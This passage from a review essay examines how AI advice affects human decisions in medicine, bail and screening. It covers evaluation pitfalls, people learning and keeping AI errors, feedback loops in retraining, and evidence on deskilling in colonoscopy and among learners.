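The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment, by contrast, often followed wrong directives even though their gauges were accurate. They were new to the task and had a second one to do at the same time, whereas the call workers already knew their job. This may explain the difference, but neither study tested it.

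According to Gupta, families whose cases the workers sent on were also more likely to receive services after the system was introduced than before. This suggests that workers were choosing cases better, but the evidence is incomplete because it leaves out the families whose cases they did not send on.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The missing families are an example of the selective labels problem, the same gap in the records that weakens training data. This gap also makes decisions hard to evaluate. For example, court records show how often judges were too lenient but not how often they were too harsh.

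Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can get around much of this problem. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without a risk score and 1,000 similar cases with one, and releases 750 people without bail each time:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 150 | 130 |
| Released and did not offend | 600 | 620 |
| Bail set, so behaviour on release is unknown | 250 | 250 |

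The first row shows 20 fewer mistaken releases. The change in the number of people who had to post bail unnecessarily can also be calculated, even though the number itself is unknown. Let *N* be the number in each 1,000 who would not offend if released. Cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a score, so *N* should be about the same for both sets. The judge set unnecessary bail for *N* − 600 people without the score and *N* − 620 with it, which is 20 fewer whatever the value of *N*. Total errors therefore fell by 40 per 1,000.

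The method works only if the score has no effect on defendants' behaviour except through the judge's decision. If the judge told defendants their scores, and this changed how they behaved after release, the comparison would be misleading.

The trial cannot measure the accuracy of the PSA alone as precisely, because the PSA sometimes recommended a signature bond for people whom the judge gave cash bail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved with a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for the PSA. Even in the best case, the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did.

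Screening programmes face the same problem with women whom radiologists do not recall. MASAI addressed it by following women for two years to see who developed cancer. Similar follow-up in PRAIM could show whether radiologists were right to reject those 1,156 alerts.

### Advice that changes later decisions

Another problem is that people change as they use a system. They may come to depend on it, learn from it or start ignoring it, and any of these can affect how they handle later cases, including those where they get no advice. At Penda, the share of visits in which a clinician's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the earlier study, apparently because clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that caused alerts.

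This can mislead trials in which the same person works both with and without advice. Suppose doctors who have never used a system are right in 80% of cases, and doctors who always use it are right in 85%. The benefit of introducing it is 5 points. Now suppose a trial gives each doctor advice on a random half of their cases, and they are still right in 85% of those:

- If they become less careful and are right in only 76% of the cases without advice, the trial will report a benefit of 9 points.
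- If they learn from the advice and are right in 83% of the cases without it, the trial will report a benefit of 2 points.

The system looks better when it makes doctors worse at working alone, and less useful when it teaches them something.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They propose measuring four effects at any given point in a trial:

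- The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when a person receives advice for the first time.
- The habituation effect is the difference between someone who has had advice all along and someone who is receiving it for the first time.
- The global effect is the difference between always having advice and never having it. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The skilling effect is the difference, when both work without advice, between someone who has just lost access to it and someone who never had it.

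If a tool helps at first but people gradually stop paying attention to it, as may have happened in the emergency department, the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect is negative. A single average would combine the two and make the tool look weak, when the hospital's actual problem is keeping people using it.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend measuring all four effects with a design in which some people always have the system, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. This removes the bias but makes the estimates less precise for a given number of participants.

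Penda's trial avoided the worst of the problem by assigning each clinician to work either with or without the assistant, although colleagues in the same clinic could still learn from one another. The Dane County trial is more vulnerable because the same judge handled cases with and without the PSA. An earlier analysis of that trial found no sign that one case affected the next, but acknowledged that its test might have been too weak to detect such an effect. In PRAIM, too, radiologists often read some mammograms with AI and others without it.

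### What the more successful systems had in common

These deployments differ so much that comparing them can only suggest why some worked better than others. One likely reason is that the more successful systems pointed out things people had missed, and people could check the advice before acting. A PRAIM alert pointed to a specific place on an image, and patients had further tests before any treatment began. A bail recommendation summarised a defendant's record for the judge, who had no test that could show whether that defendant would return to court.

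The effort that advice requires also affects whether people use it. Penda's clinicians left the first version of AI Consult unused in about 40% of visits because they had to ask for it, and use of the emergency department's system fell over the hours and weeks. Making advice automatic only partly solves this problem, since Penda's clinicians often failed to follow good advice even when they had to acknowledge it. Penda also found that clinicians ignored alerts when there were too many. PRAIM's safety net appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, and only after the radiologist had reached a conclusion.

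To catch a system's mistake, people need another source of information and the ability to use it. The child-welfare workers had both. A radiologist can also examine the whole image, but has little reason to spend time on it when the system has tagged it "normal".

Whether a trial counts as a success also depends partly on which outcome it measures. Advice can quickly change what a radiologist finds or what a clinician writes down, but recovery and length of stay depend on many other things. Penda's trial would have counted as a success if it had measured only the quality of the notes. If interval cancers had been MASAI's only outcome, the trial would have shown that AI-supported screening was not much worse than double reading, with barely half the readings.

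## Do people learn the system's errors?

People who see the results of their decisions can discover that a system is wrong. If a doctor treats patients whom the system classifies as unsuitable for treatment and they recover, the doctor can stop relying on its advice. But the advice also affects which patients the doctor treats, and so which results the doctor sees.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from patients' outcomes. They recruited physicians online and asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly classified 30 fictitious patients as "highly sensitive" to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. They then rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of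 patient from 0 to 100.

Patients' labels were unrelated to whether they recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

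| | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

Physicians gave the drug more often to "highly sensitive" patients and came to believe it worked better for those patients. The same team had earlier found this pattern among internet volunteers. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

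The false label would have harmed real patients. In the first experiment, about 13 of the 30 patients labelled "lowly sensitive" went without an effective drug, and six or seven of those 13 would have recovered with it.

### Why the false label looked true

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices produced evidence for the label. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, more of those patients recovered:

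- "Highly sensitive": (0.893 × 70%) + (0.107 × 20%) = about 65% recovered.
- "Lowly sensitive": (0.557 × 70%) + (0.443 × 20%) = about 48% recovered.

A physician who always followed the label would have seen an even larger gap, 70% against 20%. That physician also could not have discovered the error, because they would never have treated a "lowly sensitive" patient or left a "highly sensitive" one untreated.

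The other physicians could have exposed the error by looking at treated and untreated patients separately. The table shows what to expect at the average treatment rates.

| | With the drug | Without the drug | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" | 70% of 27 recovered | 20% of 3 recovered | 65% of 30 recovered |
| "Lowly sensitive" | 70% of 17 recovered | 20% of 13 recovered | 48% of 30 recovered |

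The drug raises recovery by 50 percentage points in both rows. The labels differ only in the last column, which mixes treated and untreated patients.

A single physician would have seen noisier results than this table shows. With 27 treated patients of one type and 17 of the other, chance alone would typically make the two groups' recovery rates differ by about 11 points. A physician who initially trusted the label could therefore reasonably still lean towards it after 60 patients.

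The ratings in the second experiment are harder to defend. Over 60 patients, chance would typically make the recovery rates with and without the drug differ by only about 10 points, yet the physicians gave this useless drug an average rating of 57. They also rated it about 20 points higher for "highly sensitive" patients, even though both types of patient recovered equally often.

One explanation is that people notice when treatment and recovery occur together, and pay too little attention to patients who recover without treatment. At the average treatment rates, a physician saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug, but only about eight "lowly sensitive" ones. Physicians who gave the drug more often did rate it higher, though they may have given it more often because they already believed it worked.

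The experiments had no group without labels, so they do not show how much of the belief in a useless drug came from the AI. People also form such beliefs without AI, especially when most patients recover anyway. The difference between the two ratings is the effect of the label, but the experiments cannot show whether a human colleague's classification would have had the same effect.

The physicians also had unusually little information, with no patient histories and no prior knowledge of the disease. The researchers did not say whether anyone had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues think participants probably assumed that someone had, and acknowledge that deferring to it could have been reasonable. Doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Calling the system experimental might have made the physicians pay more attention to the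 results.

### Errors that continue after the advice stops

Vinas's physicians saw the AI's labels throughout. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested what happens when the system is switched off. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in images of invented tissue. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 images, but was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light. Participants then classified 25 more images without it. Five were new to them and had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither answer was correct.

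In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with medical students. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people who had used the AI and the second for people who worked alone throughout.

| | 199 online volunteers | 86 medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 40/60 images, with the AI on | 35% against 6% | 35% against 1% |
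| Errors on the 40/60 images, after it was off | 18% against 5% | 26% against 1% |
| Evenly split images classified in line with the AI's error | 58% against 43% | 76% against 39% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistake when they worked without it. They also made the mistake on the evenly split images, for which the AI had never given advice. Noticing the AI's errors did not fully protect them, since 58% of the volunteers who used it said they had detected some.

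Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may need time to start examining the images carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. People's answers on the evenly split images support the second explanation, because inattention alone would not push them towards one answer.

The evidence on how quickly the effect fades is mixed. When the AI was switched off, errors fell by about half among the volunteers, but only from 37% to 33% in another of the 2023 experiments. Vicente and Matute (2026) reused the task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, mainly to test warnings. The error rate of participants who received no warning fell from 29% to 19%, and then no longer differed significantly from that of participants who had been warned.

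People can also learn something useful from a system. The medical students who had used the AI afterwards made almost no errors on the images it had classified correctly, while those who had not used it had an error rate of 2%. The task was so easy that the students had little room to improve.

These experiments lasted minutes, and the medical students never found out whether their answers were right. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology Data Science Institute told Scientific American that the 2023 study's premise "is not consistent with medical imaging". A radiologist draws on years of training and may later see a biopsy result that contradicts the system.

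There is some evidence from practice, however. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues (2024) in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria, although a case study cannot rule out other causes of the change. Learning a model's criteria could also improve decisions if the criteria are sound.

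Advice may also change how much evidence people require before they decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared a system that gave recommendations with one designed around hypotheses, in an experiment with 290 people. Accuracy was the same, but people who saw recommendations required less evidence, which changed the kinds of errors they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. A doctor who requires less evidence might miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms, and a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice the change.

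### How a small bias can grow

The researchers had built the errors into these simulated systems. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) began with a bias people already had. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

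Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. The network classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If labels are random except that 53% of them are "more sad", the faces don't help predict the label. The best strategy is then to answer "more sad" every time, which matches 53% of the labels, while guessing evenly would match only 50%. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on labels like these, and it answered "more sad" every time. When they instead used accurate labels with the same small bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

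Next, 50 new people judged the faces. Before they encountered the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Then, for each set of faces, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers to each set became more biased over time, and by the last block 61% were "more sad". They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they could not have copied it.

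Other groups received answers from people instead of the network, or were misled about where the answers came from.

| Who gave the advice | Who participants thought gave it | Changed their answer when the adviser disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 |
| AI | A person | 16.8% | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 |
| People | People | 11.3% | 0.9 (could be chance) |

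Both the advice and its supposed source increased the bias. The physicians in Gaube's study, by contrast, followed inaccurate advice about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a radiologist. The difference may be due to the tasks. Physicians can use their own expertise to examine an X-ray, while someone who sees 12 faces for half a second has little basis for confidence in their own judgement.

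Accurate systems had the opposite effect. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points, and an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms influenced people equally by Glickman and Sharot's measures, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

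A third experiment used pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85% of them. After seeing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

Glickman and Sharot tested only part of what they call a feedback loop. A bias passed from people to a network and then to other people. They did not retrain the network on the second group's answers, so the experiment does not show whether the bias would keep growing, level off or shrink. They also do not establish how long the effect lasts.

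No other group appears to have published a direct replication of the face experiment, successful or failed. The closest independent test is *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025). In four experiments, 782 people chose character traits for strangers from photographs, first alone and then with advice presented as coming from an AI. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias. This supports the claim that biased advice can strengthen an existing bias. But people could see the advice while they chose, so the experiments did not test whether they had learned anything from it.

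### How decisions become training data

If a hospital or public office retrains a system on its own records, decisions that the system influenced become examples for the next version. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes several ways this can happen.

In an outcome feedback loop, the decision changes what happens to the person, and developers use that outcome as training data. Suppose a hospital's records looked like those in the first of Vinas's experiments, where 65% of "highly sensitive" patients recovered and 48% of the others did. A new model trained to predict recovery from the old label would appear to confirm the label. A model that also included who received the drug could show that the label was worthless.

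In a sampling feedback loop, decisions change how much data the system has about each group. If doctors stop giving the drug to "lowly sensitive" patients, the records will eventually contain no evidence about how well it works for them.

In a model feedback loop, people's decisions become the labels used to train a new model. Whether that model repeats the error depends partly on how often people accept it. In the tissue experiment, volunteers accepted the AI's error on 35% of the 40/60 images, so 65% of their labels would still be right. A new model that learned the most common label for each kind of image could therefore correct the mistake.

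The mammography study by Taib and colleagues is less reassuring. Working alone, the median reader caught most of the cancers that the AI had missed, but caught fewer than half of them when using the AI. If the decisions made with the AI were used as labels, most of these images would be mislabelled. A screening programme could correct some of those labels when the cancers were found later, but only if someone updated the records.

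Small details of the work can affect how often people accept a system's errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that people reviewing an AI's suggestions accepted more wrong ones when they also had to type in the right value whenever they flagged an error. The value in a record marked "checked by a person" may therefore depend partly on how much effort a correction took.

The loop can also make a system look better than it is. The simulated AI would agree with 6% of the labels on the 40/60 images if the labels came from the unaided volunteers, and with 35% if they came from people who had seen its advice, even though the system had not improved. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a related problem in a study of real hospital data, where repeated updates could increase false alarms even while the AUC looked stable. For example, if every patient's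 score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same because the patients' ranking does, but more of the healthy patients cross the cut-off. Retraining on the full history worked better than updating on recent data alone.

Language models can contribute to the records more directly, by writing them. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) simulated an extreme case in which several generations of a model each learned only from clinical reports written by the previous generation. The reports' clinical content deteriorated. In a hospital, clinicians would edit some reports and write others themselves, so the experiment shows how the damage could occur but not how fast it would in practice.

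As one remedy, *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging records that an AI influenced and pausing retraining when there are too many of them. The paper reports no known case of a hospital or company doing this. Record systems may not store the necessary information, the right threshold for pausing is hard to set, and clinicians might see the tags as surveillance of their judgement.

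Tags would also miss errors that people had learned from a system and continued to make without it. After the AI was switched off, the medical students still misclassified 26% of the images it had been wrong about. A hospital would record those decisions as unaided human judgement.

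## Do people lose skills, or fail to gain them?

The medical students in Vicente's experiment learned a false rule from an AI and kept applying it. But even a system that is nearly always right could leave people worse at working alone, because they get less practice while it does part of the job. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes two ways this can happen. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had. Never-skilling is the failure to develop a skill, because the AI does the thinking the person would have learned from.

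Researchers look for both lost skills and skills never gained by measuring unaided performance, which is how well people do a task without AI. For experienced workers, they can compare unaided performance before and after the workers started using AI. Trainees have no earlier skill to lose, so researchers need to compare them with a similar group that learned without AI.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills. Most of the direct evidence about experienced doctors comes from one procedure, colonoscopy.

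### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI software can help by marking suspected growths on the live video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 for a randomised trial. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before installation with those from AI-off days in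 the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations under the new arrangement to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at the same rate as before, about six per 100 examinations, but there were too few of them to rule out a substantial change.

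Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it. Omer Ahmad of University College London called their study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, in a companion commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

### What else could explain the fall?

The trial assigned days at random only after the AI was installed, so the comparison between examinations before and after installation was not randomized. Anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate. Sánchez mentions the season as one possibility.

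Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies at the four centres rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, suggests that a heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time. But these counts leave out screening examinations, and the extra patients took appointments previously used for screening, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less, or not at all.

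A change in the patients is harder to rule out. The additional patients came from the waiting list, and the reason for referral was missing from the records for more than a third of all examinations, so the researchers could only partly adjust for it.

The results from AI-on days are also consistent with the new patients having fewer adenomas. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations (186 of 734), compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. An earlier trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If the normal unaided rate for the new patients was 22.4%, the AI should have raised it to about 27%, which is close to the observed 25.3%. Deskilling could produce the same figures if doctors had become less watchful even with the AI on. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

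The fall varied greatly between centres. The later figures here come from subtracting the "before" counts from the totals that Budzyń and colleagues report.

| Centre | Detection before AI | Detection on AI-off days | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at the best centres could be regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate over three months has probably had some good luck, and its rate over the next three will tend to be closer to average. The doctors' rates show the same pattern, with the five women falling from 37.5% to 22.4% and the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%.

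Regression to the mean can explain why the highest rates fell most, but it should also have raised the lowest ones, and no centre improved. So it can't explain the whole fall unless the centres' rates as a group were unusually high by chance before they started using AI.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may only have changed their habits, for example by searching less thoroughly because they expected a mark on the screen. A missed adenoma harms the patient either way, but the distinction matters to a hospital because a habit might reverse within days, while a lost skill would need retraining.

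In December 2025, Budzyń and two co-authors replied to letters about the study. Their reply was printed alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They described their work as hypothesis-generating and said that trials should now establish whether the effect is genuine. This describes the evidence fairly, and more modestly than Ahmad does.

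### Studies that found no lasting loss

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, points the other way. The researchers followed one centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked performance with a running total of results, in which a steady improvement or decline shows as a change in slope.

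Detection of adenomas without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced got better at finding them without it, and those with lower rates stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the study covered one centre and its team included developers of the AI system.

Three years is also long enough for people to improve through ordinary practice. Since the same doctors worked in both kinds of room, the study had no group that never used AI. The strong detectors might have improved as much or more without AI.

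In February 2026, Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data, suggesting that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% of findings without AI and 0.7% with it, and high-grade adenomas, those closest to becoming cancer, were also more common without it.

Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts behind these percentages as 31 cancers and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI, and 16 cancers and 72 high-grade adenomas with it. The groups had the same number of patients, so the percentages fit the counts only if they are shares of all the growths found. AI finds many more small growths, which makes the serious ones a smaller share of the total. Per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears.

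The difference in cancers remains, and chance would produce one this large only about 4% of the time. But the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, and a doctor is unlikely to overlook a growth of that size because of a distracting box. Okumura attributes the result to some difference between the patients that the matching missed. This is plausible, but it would mean the matching was less successful than it looked.

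*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

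| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate, after adjustment for differences in the patients. Three of the experienced doctors ended with higher rates than before and three with lower ones. The confidence interval for this group excludes a fall as steep as the Polish fall but allows one of about five percentage points.

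Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the two studies' results differ. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss may therefore be a lapse of attention that ends when people no longer expect help.

The Norwegian and Polish results may also differ for other reasons. The Norwegian figures exclude polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and a decline in Poland could have been mainly in small growths, since the rate of advanced adenomas there did not change. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

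None of these studies tests what many years of disuse would do. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had worked with an automated system, not an AI one, for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their software had taken over whole tasks, whereas a doctor who uses AI in a colonoscopy still has to steer the camera and watch the screen. The accountants are therefore probably a better guide to what happens when an AI does an entire report or diagnosis.

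### Learners who can ask for the answer

The evidence that AI can stop people learning is stronger, because researchers can assign learners to work with or without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 participants. Some could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar while they practised fractions or reading comprehension, and others practised alone. The assistant already had each fraction problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

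| Experiment | People analysed | Problems solved unaided, after AI against never AI | Problems skipped, after AI against never AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% against 74% | 20% against 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% against 77% | 10% against 7% (could be chance) |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% against 89% | 8% against 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect because its exclusion rule removed the weakest participants from the group working alone but left them in the group with AI. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who could not do fractions at all. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI, because people who could not do fractions could get correct answers from the assistant.

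The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and 6 is the better estimate for fractions. The difference in skipping was no longer clear.

The result is better evidence of missed practice than of deskilling, although these adults had presumably learned fractions at school. The final problems were mostly harder than those in the initial test, yet people who had practised alone solved about the same share of both, apparently because working through 11 problems and seeing the solutions had prepared them. One of the three final problems also repeated a practice problem, which would favour anyone who had worked it out by hand.

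How often participants skipped problems reflects their willingness to try. Liu and colleagues propose that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. People who never struggle alone may also not find out what they can do. The experiments tested neither explanation. They lasted about 15 minutes, with the final problems immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the participants would still have been behind the next day.

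Professionals can also fail to gain new skills when they use AI. In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin reported an experiment at the AI company Anthropic (summarised by Lenharo). They gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All could search the web and read instructions, but only half had an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The engineers could already program, so those with the assistant learned less of a new skill rather than losing an old one.

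### Does help do harm by replacing effort?

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation for such results in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. People build a skill by reasoning about a problem, trying an approach, finding out that it fails and revising it. Someone who receives the answer at the start can finish the task without doing any of this. But a learner who gets too little help and is stuck may learn nothing. Education researchers call this tension the assistance dilemma, and *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) applies it to when an AI should step in and how much it should reveal.

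If the explanation is right, AI should do little harm when it leaves the effort to learners, and it may even help them learn. The results of Liu's second experiment fit this prediction. Among participants given an assistant, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. The groups had done about equally well in the initial test. Afterwards, those who had asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for those who had practised without an assistant available.

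But people chose how to use the assistant. Those who had it and ignored it did best, at 89%, and ignoring it is unlikely to have taught them more than not having it would have. They were probably more determined to begin with, and the same may be true of people who asked for hints.

Randomised comparisons avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Ordinary access to the model made their later unaided work worse. A version designed to guide them reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites work that links Socratic dialogue, in which the assistant asks questions instead of answering them, to better learning.

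In the most informative trial, a three-month study described by Knowledge at Wharton, Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani randomly assigned more than 200 students in chess clubs to two kinds of AI training. One group received tips only at moments the system selected. The other received the same tips and could also ask for more, including the best next move. The first group improved by 64% and the second by 30%. The difference remained weeks after the training ended.

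Students who could ask for the best move did so sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking every three or four moves. They knew this was bad for them. One said in an interview that the option would not help them win games against people later. Strong players also asked too often, and students who played for enjoyment asked only somewhat less often.

This is good evidence that on-demand access to AI can undermine learning, and that warning people may not be enough. But both groups had AI, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the automatic tips taught students more than training without AI would have. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, also recommends limiting the number of requests or delaying hints by perhaps 30 seconds. These designs follow from the explanation, but the trial did not compare them.

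Wu and colleagues tried a milder restriction, deducting points for help. They gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order, with one point for each puzzle solved. In the middle of the session, some people could click a button to learn the correct position of one object, losing either 0.1 or 0.18 points per request. Everyone worked alone before and after.

The researchers measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute. This rose by 1.95 among people who never had the button, by 1.66 among those who had the expensive version and by 1.32 among those who had the cheap one. The order is what the theory predicts, but the evidence for it is weak:

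- The test comparing the cheap button with no button looked for a difference in only one direction and accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm. By the usual standard, the difference could easily be chance.
- The same lenient test was needed to conclude that people used the cheap button more often than the expensive one.
- The three groups were equally accurate at the end. People who had had the cheap button took longer, about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for those who had never had one.
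- Of the 82 people who had a button, 33 never pressed it, which would dilute any effect.

A further analysis tested the proposed mechanism more directly. People who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. Here too, participants chose when to ask for help, and persistent people may both wait longer before asking and learn faster. The estimate for time spent working before asking also only just excludes zero.

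When Wu and colleagues predicted people's final performance from their performance midway through the session, they overestimated those who had used the AI and underestimated those who had not. The cause is uncertain, but a supervisor who sees only a trainee's AI-assisted work may also overestimate the trainee.

### Can professionals learn from AI on the job?

In real work, an AI often points out something a trainee has missed, which is closer to giving feedback than giving an answer. Penda's assistant commented only on entries clinicians had already made, and over time their initial entries triggered fewer serious alerts. This fits the effort explanation, but the clinicians still had the assistant, so we don't know how well they would do without it.

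Trainees in colonoscopy also find more adenomas when they use AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and confirmed this immediate benefit, but identifies the effect on later performance without AI as the priority for future research.

Two small studies begin to address that question. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. In the Norwegian study, the seven less experienced doctors showed no clear benefit and no sign of harm after the AI was removed. On average, almost a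 year and a half passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss. Several of them also performed very few examinations in the last phase.

AI that draws a box around a suspected polyp during a colonoscopy may do relatively little harm to a doctor's skills, because the doctor must still expose the whole bowel wall and judge whether the marked spot is a growth. A chatbot that names the diagnosis and the treatment leaves the doctor much less to do.

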